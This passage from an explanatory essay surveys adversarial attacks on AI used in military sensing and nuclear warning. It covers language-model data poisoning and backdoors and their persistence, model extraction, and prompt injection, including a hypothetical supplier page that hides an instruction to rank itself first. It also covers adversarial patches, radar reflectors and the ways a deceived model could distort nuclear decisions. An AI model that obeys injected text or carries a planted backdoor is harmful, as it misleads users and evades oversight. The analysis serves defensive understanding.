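With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If success had depended on this share, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest. Souly and colleagues think larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

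They found the same pattern in two other settings. When they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples again determined whether it learned to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so that the model would obey harmful requests containing the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

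The result is well supported for what the study tested, but it is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. In its account of the work, Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen document into the training data, since someone who can place one web page can always make it longer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the study doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex scheme for stealing data.

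A follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), supports this caution. The team poisoned only the first, web-text stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, about 500,000 documents by their figures, the result depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. With a rare string that the attacker had to insert, the figure was 10.5 per cent. It fell to 1.4 per cent in a single run that used the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish study. The 250 documents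 used in that study are therefore not enough for every backdoor.

They also found that the attack succeeded more often in larger models. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, and with the ordinary-text trigger the success rate rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Nobody has shown whether the trend continues in the far larger models now in use. Tests of the agents' general ability did not reveal the backdoor.

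Evidence is mixed on whether later, clean training removes a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor that had worked every time still worked in 7 to 20 per cent of cases after clean fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, did not reliably remove what remained. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on pairs of better and worse answers switched off a backdoor from an earlier stage. The experiments differ in how the researchers planted the backdoor and what training followed, so a developer can't count on either outcome.

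A narrow model for missile warning would presumably not be trained on the open web, but the language models that military staff might use to summarise reports are first trained there. A defence ministry that adapts a commercial model inherits whatever was in its training text.

### Copying a model

Model extraction means learning about a model's design or parameters by sending it queries. This is easy with the truck model if the attacker can see the score. The attacker submits a black picture with a single white pixel, and the score is that pixel's weight. After 10,000 such queries, one for each pixel, the attacker has the whole model.

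Vassilev and colleagues cite results showing that exact extraction of a neural network is impossible, and that even building a copy that always behaves the same way can require an impractical amount of computation. However, researchers have recovered one layer of large commercial language models through queries alone, and have reconstructed simple networks from the electromagnetic signals that a chip gives off while it runs.

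Attackers usually extract a model to prepare for another attack, so a partial copy is often enough. The copy turns a black-box problem into something close to a white-box one, because the attacker can compute gradients on it, try thousands of altered inputs in private, and show the real system only the best of them. Researchers used this approach against the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint. They trained a model to imitate the system, used the imitation to learn what the real system responded to, and then got messages past it.

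Extraction is mainly a concern for commercial products that armed forces buy, since an opponent may be able to buy the same product and query it. Query limits slow attackers, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get around them. A spy or hacker who steals the model's parameters doesn't need extraction.

### Prompt injection

Language models are vulnerable to all of these attacks and to one more, which requires no mathematics. A language model receives its input as a single stream of text, usually with the developer's instructions first ("You are a helpful assistant..."), then the user's request, then any documents needed for the task. Nothing in the structure of this input forces the model to treat the instructions as commands and the documents as information. The model learns to tell them apart only through training, and it can get this wrong.

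In a hypothetical example, a purchasing manager asks an AI assistant to compare five suppliers from their websites. One supplier has added a line to its site telling any AI that reads the page to rank the firm first and not mention the line. The text is white on a white background, so the manager doesn't see it. If the model follows the instruction, the manager gets a fluent comparison that ranks the wrong supplier first.

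This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. Users can also inject instructions, usually to get around a developer's restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model receives both through a single channel.

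Besides distorting a summary, an attacker can use injected text to instruct a model to stop using its search tool or to do a long, pointless task that delays the answer. If the model has access to private files, the attacker can request their contents. Smith and Ingram cite a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which documents the model consulted could make it leak data. The damage can be greater with an agent, because it may act on the instruction before anyone has read its output.

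Prompt injection can also use the older gradient methods. Researchers have applied these methods to models with public parameters to compute strings of text that make a model more likely to obey whatever request accompanies them. Some of these strings also transfer to closed models.

These attacks depend on who wrote the text the model reads. An assistant that sees only its own organisation's manuals is fairly safe, unless someone inside tampers with them. An assistant used for intelligence analysis is much more exposed, because much of its raw material comes from foreign news, social media and intercepted messages. An opponent wrote some of that text and may expect a machine to read it.

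## Do these attacks work on real military sensors?

Few people outside government can test a military sensor in service, so the public evidence comes from stand-ins, such as a Jeep filmed from a drone or simulated radar echoes. The broadest study, and the main sceptical one, is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. They asked how an enemy might hide a valuable target from the Pentagon's AI, and concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies.

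In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, US forces search for a target with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI examines the data, and people check only what it flags. The enemy can alter the target or its signals but has no access to the US network. It could try to hide the target, causing a false negative, or use decoys to cause false positives. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding and left decoys for later work, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. Their conclusion therefore doesn't cover a false warning of nuclear attack, which is a false positive.

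### How much does the attacker need to know?

The researchers first tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the target model. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, and it labelled 73 per cent of new pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method under five assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. In all but the first case, the attacker had to work from a substitute model.

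| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Even the least informed attacker made the network nearly useless, since random guessing among ten equally common kinds of object would be right 10 per cent of the time. Complete secrecy raised the network's accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points.

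But the last row probably overstates how well an attacker would do. Zhang and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 pictures are so alike that the substitute ended up very similar to the target. When they blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the target's accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 per cent. A foreign army trying to imitate a secret US sensor would probably face a larger mismatch. The attack also changed every pixel digitally, which the enemy in the researchers' scenario can't do.

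They tried two defences, and both had drawbacks. A defender can split the training data among three models and keep two in reserve in case someone steals the first. But each model is then weaker, and under the black-box attack the three scored 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all the data. Shuffling the pixels before they reach the model made the attacks much less effective but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent.

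### A patch on a Jeep

For a physical test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the three object detectors that would search the footage.

In digital tests, the patches cut detection to nearly zero for all three models, but outdoors they worked only from low altitude. At 100 feet, they caused a detector to report the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared. This limit is approximate because the report shows sample frames but doesn't give success rates by height.

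Military surveillance aircraft fly much higher. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an enemy would need a patch at least the size of a football field to fool them, which would rule out hiding anything that moves.

They add that even a nearly perfect patch wouldn't protect a moving vehicle. Video usually has 30 frames a second. If a patch hides the vehicle in 99 per cent of frames, the detector finds it in

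30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames per second,

or once every 3.3 seconds. They think this is enough for good software to follow the vehicle's path.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes, as they say in a note, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. Successive video frames are taken from almost the same height and angle, in almost the same light. The patches' effect depended on height in their own flights, so a patch would tend to work or fail for many frames in a row. If the failures came in one-second runs and still made up 1 per cent of the frames, the vehicle would be exposed about once every 100 seconds. If success depended on something that lasts a whole flight, such as the weather, the patch might hide the vehicle on 99 flights and fail throughout the hundredth.

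The 3.3-second figure also assumes that the software acts on a single frame. Detectors sometimes report vehicles that aren't there, so software that acted on every detection would follow many false ones. If it waited for two detections in a row, it would find the vehicle only about once in 10,000 frames, or every five and a half minutes, even if the errors were independent. Repeated looks help the defender, but much less than the figure suggests.

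### Other tests from the air

Patches have had some effect on cameras more than 100 feet up. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, filmed cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres (about 130 feet) up, and from a drone at 60 metres (about 200 feet). A printed sheet of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof lowered the detector's confidence to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level, depending on the car and the light. The team had full knowledge of the detector and had designed the patches using pictures of the same street and car park, advantages a real attacker would rarely have.

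Lower confidence doesn't always mean a missed car, since the operator sets the threshold for detection. The outdoor test also had no plain or random sheet for comparison. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered confidence by 29 per cent in the street and 51 per cent in the car park, so part of the outdoor effect may have come simply from covering the roof.

Digital tests were also a poor guide to which patch would work best outdoors. Strips laid around the car did better than a roof patch in the digital street scene, but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found the same digital ranking in new runs. Their outdoor figures come from Du and colleagues, so their paper isn't a second field test.

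Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the effect of distance in simulation. They designed a two-metre roof decal using only colours their printer could reproduce. Against a model that marks which pixels of an aerial image belong to a vehicle, the decal succeeded in 69 per cent of cases from 19 to 30 metres overhead, but in 3.6 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. Against four object detectors, it did at most 2.6 percentage points better than an ordinary object of the same size.

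They then put printed decals on die-cast model cars and photographed the cars from distances scaled to match the simulation. None of the 21 attempts succeeded. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent, so the result is consistent with the simulation's prediction of about 12 per cent. They warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

Another of their experiments shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the view in advance. They made a separate printable decal for each of 24 simulated images, and all 24 succeeded. A single decal designed for every vehicle, height and position succeeded on only 42 per cent of the same images. A drone can approach from any direction, so an attacker who fears drones needs the general-purpose decal.

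These studies agree that patches fail when the camera can't resolve them. Whether it can depends on the lens as well as the altitude. A long lens at 25,000 feet could in principle record a truck, and any patch on its roof, in as much detail as a drone's camera does at 100 feet. The football-field estimate therefore seems more convincing for wide views than for close-ups.

Recent work at close range has had better results. In *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a way to train more resistant aerial detectors, a physical patch was nearly as effective as its digital version, but the test space was so small that the researchers used palm-sized cars to study motion blur. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that patterned clothing significantly reduced how often models meant for drone surveillance detected people. More realistic evidence may come from DARPA, which is building a red team to attack battlefield AI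 in the field.

### Infrared and radar

Missile warning depends on infrared and radar, where coloured patterns are of little use. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that an attacker can't simply reuse a visible-light patch against a thermal camera. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut heat-blocking material into computer-optimised shapes. A person wearing one evaded an infrared detector more than 88 per cent of the time at distances over 25 metres.

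*AdvDyn* (2026) describes an array of 24 panels that an attacker can switch electronically to change how much heat each one radiates without changing its temperature. The attacker can therefore choose a new pattern as conditions change. This could make it easier to fool a sensor from several positions, because no single pattern would have to work from all of them.

Zhang and colleagues studied synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite. An attacker can disturb the picture with corner reflectors, cheap metal objects with three faces that send a radar pulse back towards its source. A reflector one foot wide can give as strong an echo as an object of 500 square metres.

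The team added simulated reflector echoes to public radar images of ten types of military vehicle, rather than placing reflectors in the field. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how well a model finds and identifies the vehicles. The model scored 57 per cent on clean images and 32 per cent when each vehicle had a reflector at its centre. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56 per cent.

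Retraining therefore almost completely cancelled this attack, but the team tested retraining only against a small reflector in a known position. They expect that a large enough reflector, or several together, could still hide a vehicle completely. They consider this a poor tactic, though, because the bright spots would show an analyst where to send a camera.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated a more careful attack. They calculated positions for four reflectors that would work even when the attacker doesn't know the angle from which the radar will view the target. When the attacker had full knowledge of one widely used model, the attack fooled it 69.1 per cent of the time. They also reviewed earlier attacks on radar target recognition and found only simulated tests.

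### Intercepted speech and combined sensors

The signals-intelligence part of the RAND study tested software that identifies speakers in intercepted recordings. On clips from 100 Mandarin speakers, the software named the right person 82 per cent of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues compared a gradient-based attack with three crude changes to the sound:

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
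|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Gradient-based attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The most effective change, reducing the sampling rate by 10 per cent, was also one of the simplest. It severely damaged identification, yet a listener wouldn't notice it. But the comparison was unfair to the gradient attack, which its inventors had designed to fool transcription software. Used for that purpose, it made a transcription model write "continue forward" when the speaker had said "we plan on retreating".

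That attack required full knowledge of the model and failed when the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. A newer attack on speaker recognition requires only the ability to query the model. It has worked over the air 70 to 100 per cent of the time, but those tests took place in quiet laboratories with the speaker next to the microphone. The speech results are the least reassuring in the study because the team thought such attacks could be close to mattering in real operations.

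They recommend combining different sensors, because a patch that fools a camera has no effect on a radar. Their evidence is a case study of a 2018 accident in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

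Zhang and colleagues conclude that a majority vote between sensors may not be enough, because several can fail together, and that software should keep tracking an object even when its label changes. This advice is sensible, but nobody had attacked the car they studied. The value of dual phenomenology depends on the sensors' errors staying independent, and the study doesn't test whether combined sensors would withstand an enemy who attacked all of them at once.

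### Poisoned pictures of tanks

An enemy could also tamper with a model during training. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to plant a backdoor in a military object detector. They collected 1,456 public pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some of the training pictures and labelled every object in those pictures as a military truck. If the attack worked, the trained detector would label any object as a military truck whenever the patch was present.

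The poisoning attack worked poorly. With 20 per cent of the training pictures poisoned, the detector made the intended mistake at most 10 per cent of the time. With 40 per cent poisoned, that rate reached 52 per cent at best, but the detector's score on clean pictures fell from 94 to 72 out of 100, which a developer would notice. The detectors also mistook objects in clean pictures for trucks, in many cases at least as often as in pictures with the patch. The wrong labels may therefore have made the models less accurate in general without training them to respond to the patch.

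These shares are high, but the dataset was so small that 40 per cent of it is fewer than 600 pictures. The experiment doesn't show whether an attacker would need the same share of a larger dataset or only a similar number of pictures. The high shares therefore don't necessarily mean that this attack is much harder than the one on language models, where 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor.

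The team also built a filter called AutoDetect to find poisoned pictures before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress ordinary pictures and rebuild them. The network tends to rebuild an unfamiliar patch badly, so a large error in one part of a picture suggests poisoning. Given a random poisoned picture and a random clean one from the military set, the filter would rate the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94 per cent of the time. But it could barely detect patches 10 or 15 pixels wide, and the most successful attack at the 30 per cent poisoning rate had used a 10-pixel patch.

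Liezenga and colleagues inserted all their patches digitally, and most of their pictures were taken from the ground. They call for larger and more realistic military datasets before anyone draws firm conclusions about the attack or the filter.

### Easier ways to attack

Zhang and colleagues have another reason to doubt that a real enemy would use these methods. They argue that an intruder who can alter pixels inside the network can also launch more destructive attacks. Smith and Ingram make a similar argument and mention attacks that slow the system down or flood it with false positives.

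An enemy outside the network could also use a radio transmitter. Some can record a radar's pulses and send back altered copies, which can place false objects anywhere in the radar image. This requires tracking the radar very accurately, but it would fool human analysts as well as software. An enemy able to do it therefore has little reason to design a signal that fools only the software.

The argument is especially strong for false warnings, because an intruder who could feed false launch data into the warning network wouldn't need to craft an adversarial example. In 1979, a training tape fed such data into the network by accident.

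This argument is weaker when the intruder wants to remain unnoticed. Cutting a link alerts the operators, but causing a model to discard a few real detections may not. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that subtle changes would let an intruder stay in the network. The argument also doesn't apply to poisoning through public data, because that requires no access to the military network.

### From vehicles to missiles

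None of these experiments used a missile-warning sensor, so any conclusion about nuclear warning is an inference. The limit on resolution should apply even more strongly to warning satellites, which detect rocket plumes from a great distance. An attacker could not attach a patch to a plume and would have to alter something much coarser, such as the brightness or motion of the heat source. Warning radars look for objects in flight, so results about reflectors on parked vehicles have little bearing on them, and decoys and jamming are more relevant.

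The evidence that hiding is difficult probably also applies to missiles, at least in a large attack. Suppose a method has a 99 per cent chance of hiding each missile, and its failures are independent. Its chance of hiding all 100 missiles in an attack is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. As with the Jeep, the result would be different if the failures were correlated. A method that exploited one weakness in the model might hide every missile or none.

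Repeated observation should make false positives harder to produce as well. If the warning software requires several consistent detections, an attacker has to fake a launch for as long as a real one would last. The same requirement would delay reports of real launches, and a president has only minutes to decide how to respond.

Retraining is a much less useful remedy in nuclear warning, because a false warning of attack might need to succeed only once. Zhang and colleagues expect defenders to discover an attack, develop a countermeasure over days or weeks, and prevent the enemy from using the same trick twice. In their scenario, a successful decoy wastes an analyst's time and provides an example for training.

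A fixed sensor's predictable view may also make it easier to fool than a drone. Many warning satellites stay above the same point on the equator, and ground radars don't move, so a foreign government knows roughly how they will view a given launch site. The results for decals made for a single image suggest that this knowledge could help an attacker considerably. But the government couldn't see how the American software classified its test launches, so it would have to practise on a substitute trained with data from its own sensors.

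## What could a deceived model do to a nuclear decision?

An opponent who deceived a model in a warning or intelligence system would still be several steps away from changing a nuclear decision. Officers would have to believe the output and pass it on, and a president would have to act on it. The harm could come about in four ways:

- A model reports an attack that nobody has launched, and the president retaliates.
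- A model misses a real attack, or recognises it too late.
- Intelligence models give leaders a wrong picture of what the opponent intends, so that they misread whatever happens next.
- Leaders suspect that someone has tampered with a model and stop believing it, even though it is sound.

There is no public record of any of these happening in a nuclear command system. The evidence consists of false alarms with ordinary causes, a few exercises and a lot of expert argument.

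### Four false alarms

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, counted 147 conferences in 18 months at which American officers had to assess a possible threat to North America. The officers then called in more senior people only four times. The table lists four of the best-known false alarms of the Cold War, two of them from those 18 months.

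| Date | What went wrong | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | A US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, which looked like dozens of missiles | Officers doubted that the Soviet Union would attack while its leader was in New York |
| November 1979 | A technician loaded a training tape into a NORAD computer, and screens showed 1,400 missiles | Radars and satellites showed no attack |
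| June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into NORAD's messages | The sensors showed no attack, and the counts made no sense |
| September 1983 | Soviet satellites reported five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false |

These alarms show only how people coped when a warning system accidentally gave them wrong information. None of them involved an attack on a model or any other deliberate deception.

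The 1960 report put NORAD on its highest alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. No warning satellites were in service yet, so the officers had no other kind of sensor to check. By the usual account, they hesitated because Nikita Khrushchev was at the United Nations that week.

The figure of 1,400 missiles in 1979 comes from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers cancelled the alert because radars and satellites showed no sign of an attack. Relations with Moscow also happened to be fairly calm, which made people sceptical from the beginning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

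The false alarms of June 1980 are the best documented. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that at 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty officer had ordered the bomber crews to start their engines.

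About a minute later, NORAD declared that no sensor had detected anything. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer convened one conference and then a more senior one, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. The conferences were not over until 32 minutes after the first false reading. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false counts returned and the crews ran to their bombers again.

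Officers later told Hart and Goldwater's staff that they had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would follow, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

Petrov's alarm is harder to reconstruct. He apparently reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, though *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* cautions that the full story is more complicated. Gizmodo quotes him as saying he had a "funny feeling" in his gut.

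### Would the same checks catch a deception?

The most useful check in 1979 and 1980 was to look at the sensor data directly. It worked because both errors entered the system after the sensors. Strategic Air Command had two displays, one fed by NORAD and one fed directly by the satellites and some of the radars, and only the first was wrong. If both displays instead used the output of a learned model that processed the sensor data, a deceived model would produce the same error on both. The check would still work only if the command kept a feed that bypassed the model.

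The second check, whether the numbers make sense, is much weaker against an opponent, because a deceiver would try to produce plausible numbers rather than the nonsense a broken chip produces. The closest historical parallel is the 1979 tape, which was designed to look like a real attack. It apparently did, and people recognized the alarm as false only when they checked the sensors.

In 1960 and 1983, officers relied on their expectations of how and when a war would start. An opponent can study those expectations too, and wait for a crisis in which an attack seems likely.

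After the 1980 alarms, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, assured President Carter in a memo quoted by Time that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. The record up to then supported him. But a successful deception would produce information that looked unambiguous, and the record contains no such case. There are also few obvious candidates who would gain from deliberately causing a false warning. This path has the best historical evidence that warnings go wrong, but there is little evidence that anyone would try to cause a false one.

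### When two sensors share a weakness

Since independent sensors did so much to end the alarms of 1979 and 1980, it is worth working out how much protection a shared weakness would remove. Suppose that a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the probability that both do so on the same day is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the satellite's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the radar. The probability becomes

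(0.01 × 0.001) + (0.99 × 0.001 × 0.001), or about 0.000011,

which is about once in 250 years. A link that affects only one of the satellite's false alarms in 100 makes joint false alarms 11 times as frequent. If the link affected 10 per cent of them, the two sensors would agree by mistake about once in 27 years.

A joint alarm would also be much less informative. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in a million and the pair detects 98 per cent of attacks. About half of all joint alarms would be real if the errors were independent, but only about 8 per cent would be real with the 1 per cent link.

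Improving the individual sensors would help little, because the shared cause now produces most of the joint alarms. Halving the radar's unrelated false alarms would lengthen the interval only from about 250 to about 260 years.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones, but AI could create such a link in several ways. One model might merge both feeds and produce a single assessment. A commander could then mistake an error in that model for agreement between two sensors. The 1979 alarm was similar in that several command centres received the same warning from one computer. *False Alarm*, a memo to the president, explains that the system automatically sent the warning to centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

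Two separate models can share a weakness if they learned from the same data. For instance, if developers trained a satellite model and a radar model on the same simulations, a mistake or a planted example in those simulations could affect both.

An opponent who acts on both sensors at once can also link their failures. This is the hardest case to estimate, because years of normal operation would show only how often the sensors fail together by accident.

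### A missed attack

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), written for RAND, is the best-known analysis of how AI might lead a state to strike first. Geist and Lohn held three workshops in 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Each had 15 to 19 participants, mostly specialists in nuclear security or AI. Geist and Lohn sorted the participants' opinions into three camps.

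"Complacents" thought that the tasks that could upset the nuclear balance, such as finding every mobile missile launcher, were too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought that AI could frighten a rival even without working well. A state that believed its launchers were exposed might build more weapons or fire first. "Subversionists" focused on how easily an opponent could trick the AI.

The Subversionist argument leads to opposite conclusions. A state that trusts its ability to fool a rival's tracking software will worry less about losing its launchers, which makes a crisis calmer. But if a state believed it had found a pattern of launches that the rival's warning model would classify as harmless, a surprise attack would look feasible. Geist and Lohn emphasise that beliefs about AI matter as much as its real abilities, so that state could start a war even if it was wrong about the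 model.

Deceiving a model into missing an attack would help the attacker only against forces that depend on warning, such as bombers on the ground, missiles in silos and command posts. Submarines at sea could still retaliate after the first warheads landed. The attacker would also be risking its survival on a deception it could test only on a substitute for the real system. No sane government would take that risk in peacetime. Leaders who already believed that war was coming might judge it differently, because they would be comparing a doubtful first strike with waiting for the other side's.

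Dual phenomenology protects less against a suppressed warning than against a false one. If commanders wait for both sensors to agree, an attacker needs to suppress only one to create doubt. In American practice, a satellite detection alone is enough to start a conference, so the doubt would probably delay a decision by minutes rather than hide the attack altogether, though those minutes could be most of the time a president has.

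Geist and Lohn's study records informed opinion rather than test results. They acknowledge that the AI specialists they invited were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the workshops may have under-represented the Complacents. But the future they thought most relevant, in which AI surpasses people at many tasks and remains easy to trick, describes 2026 fairly well.

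Later writers have qualified the argument. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, agree that learned models bring new weaknesses, and worry especially about peripheral systems, such as the satellites that relay images and the simulators that planners use. But they concede that it is not easy to trace a path from a compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch.

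*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* raises a more basic objection. It suggests that the technology may matter less than the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures. In 1980, the procedures kept the alert going long after the officers had stopped believing the data. This is a serious objection, but the post also identifies a difference that AI would make. NORAD knew what its sensors had detected and could say so. If the display had come from a complex model, a call to NORAD might have settled nothing, because the people there might not have known how the model had arrived at its output.

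### A distorted picture of the opponent

A model outside the warning system could change how leaders interpret a warning, as the earlier example of trucks labelled as missile launchers showed. This is the main concern of Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once led Project Maven, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He warns that errors from a flawed or manipulated model could pass from one system to the next, and that the people making nuclear decisions might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading. He adds that an opponent could fabricate recordings of leaders or produce disinformation tailored to the signs that warning analysts look for. Saltini thinks that being able to deceive systems that feed nuclear command could also tempt a state to strike pre-emptively.

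The invented sensor from the first section, with its one false alarm in 10,000 quiet days, shows how much a false picture could matter. Its alarms were only 1 per cent likely to be real when an attack came on one day in a million. Suppose that tampered intelligence convinces the president that the chance of an attack today is one in 10,000. The calculation becomes

(0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.0001), or about 50 per cent.

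If the president already believes that the chance of an attack is one in 100, the same alarm implies an attack with 99 per cent probability, even though nobody has touched the sensor and it is no less accurate than before. This is also why it was lucky that November 1979 was calm. During a confrontation, people would have been much readier to believe the same training tape.

Armed forces already use AI for intelligence, so more of this path exists than of the other three. The checks are also weaker, because an officer can ask a radar station to confirm a missile warning but has no instrument that measures an opponent's intentions.

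However, a false picture would lead to a launch only if a second event, such as an ambiguous warning or a military accident, turned suspicion into a decision. Intelligence judgements also usually form over days or weeks, which gives diplomats, spies and rival agencies time to contradict them. Analysts have misread opponents without AI, so it would be hard to prove afterwards how much a model had contributed. Of the four paths, this is probably the easiest for an opponent to start and the hardest to direct towards a particular result.

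### Loss of trust in a sound system

An opponent may be able to destroy trust in a model just by making its users think it has been fooled, while the other paths require actually fooling it.

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which players acted as national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries. The scenario gave them more AI as it went on, from single tools to merged data streams, decision support and targeting. The players often asked how they could be sure that nobody had poisoned their data. This worried them especially when they had to rely on one system that combined many streams. They also worried that leaders would mistrust the system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong.

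Some players suggested returning to the last dataset they had trusted, and others asked whether that was technically possible. Overall, the players trusted human advice more than machine advice. A few wanted to leave the AI running during the crisis just to see how accurate it was.

The exercise shows that specialists take the problem seriously, but it does not show how real leaders would behave. The players knew they were there to discuss AI in nuclear command, so they had good reason to think about tampering. Wehsener and colleagues also say the results would probably have been very different without AI researchers in the room, since the researchers knew which questions to ask.

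A simple calculation suggests that the fear is reasonable. In the example with two independent sensors, about half of all joint alarms were real. Suppose a commander now believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has rigged both sensors to sound today. Tampering is then 1,000 times as likely as a real attack, so if both alarms sound, the commander should put the chance of an attack at only about 0.1 per cent. The suspicion makes the alarms almost useless as evidence, even if the sensors are working properly.

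Hart and Goldwater saw a version of this problem in 1980. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided the data were false, and asked whether those officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. They did not answer it. Training officers to expect such a trick would help with a real attack, but it could make a false alarm harder to end. An officer who thinks bad data may be cover for incoming missiles will be reluctant to tell the bomber crews to stand down.

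A government that lost faith in its warning system could return to slower methods it trusted, which might do no harm if it had time. It could also ignore a true warning, or decide that it was about to go blind and should use its weapons while it still knew where they were. Wehsener and colleagues mention this last danger when they discuss AI attacks on the data that nuclear command depends on.

The easiest way for an opponent to interfere with a nuclear decision is to undermine trust in the model. This can begin with a rumour, a boast or one discovered intrusion, and the defender then has to prove that a model with billions of parameters contains nothing hidden. A few officers who distrust a screen are a useful protection against a false warning, but doubt becomes dangerous when it spreads to every source of information at once.

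### Could better filtering make war less likely?

All four paths assume that something has gone wrong with a model. But a model that works could prevent accidental wars, and Geist and Lohn take this possibility seriously.

Their argument begins with a contradiction in nuclear strategy. To be sure of retaliating, a state may plan to launch its missiles while an attack is still on its way, but that plan makes every false alarm more dangerous, as the Soviet malfunction of 1983 showed. More reliable warning would let the state keep its plan with less risk of acting on a mistake. Better intelligence might also make it harder to prepare a surprise attack. If states had less reason to fear such an attack, they might eventually manage with smaller arsenals.

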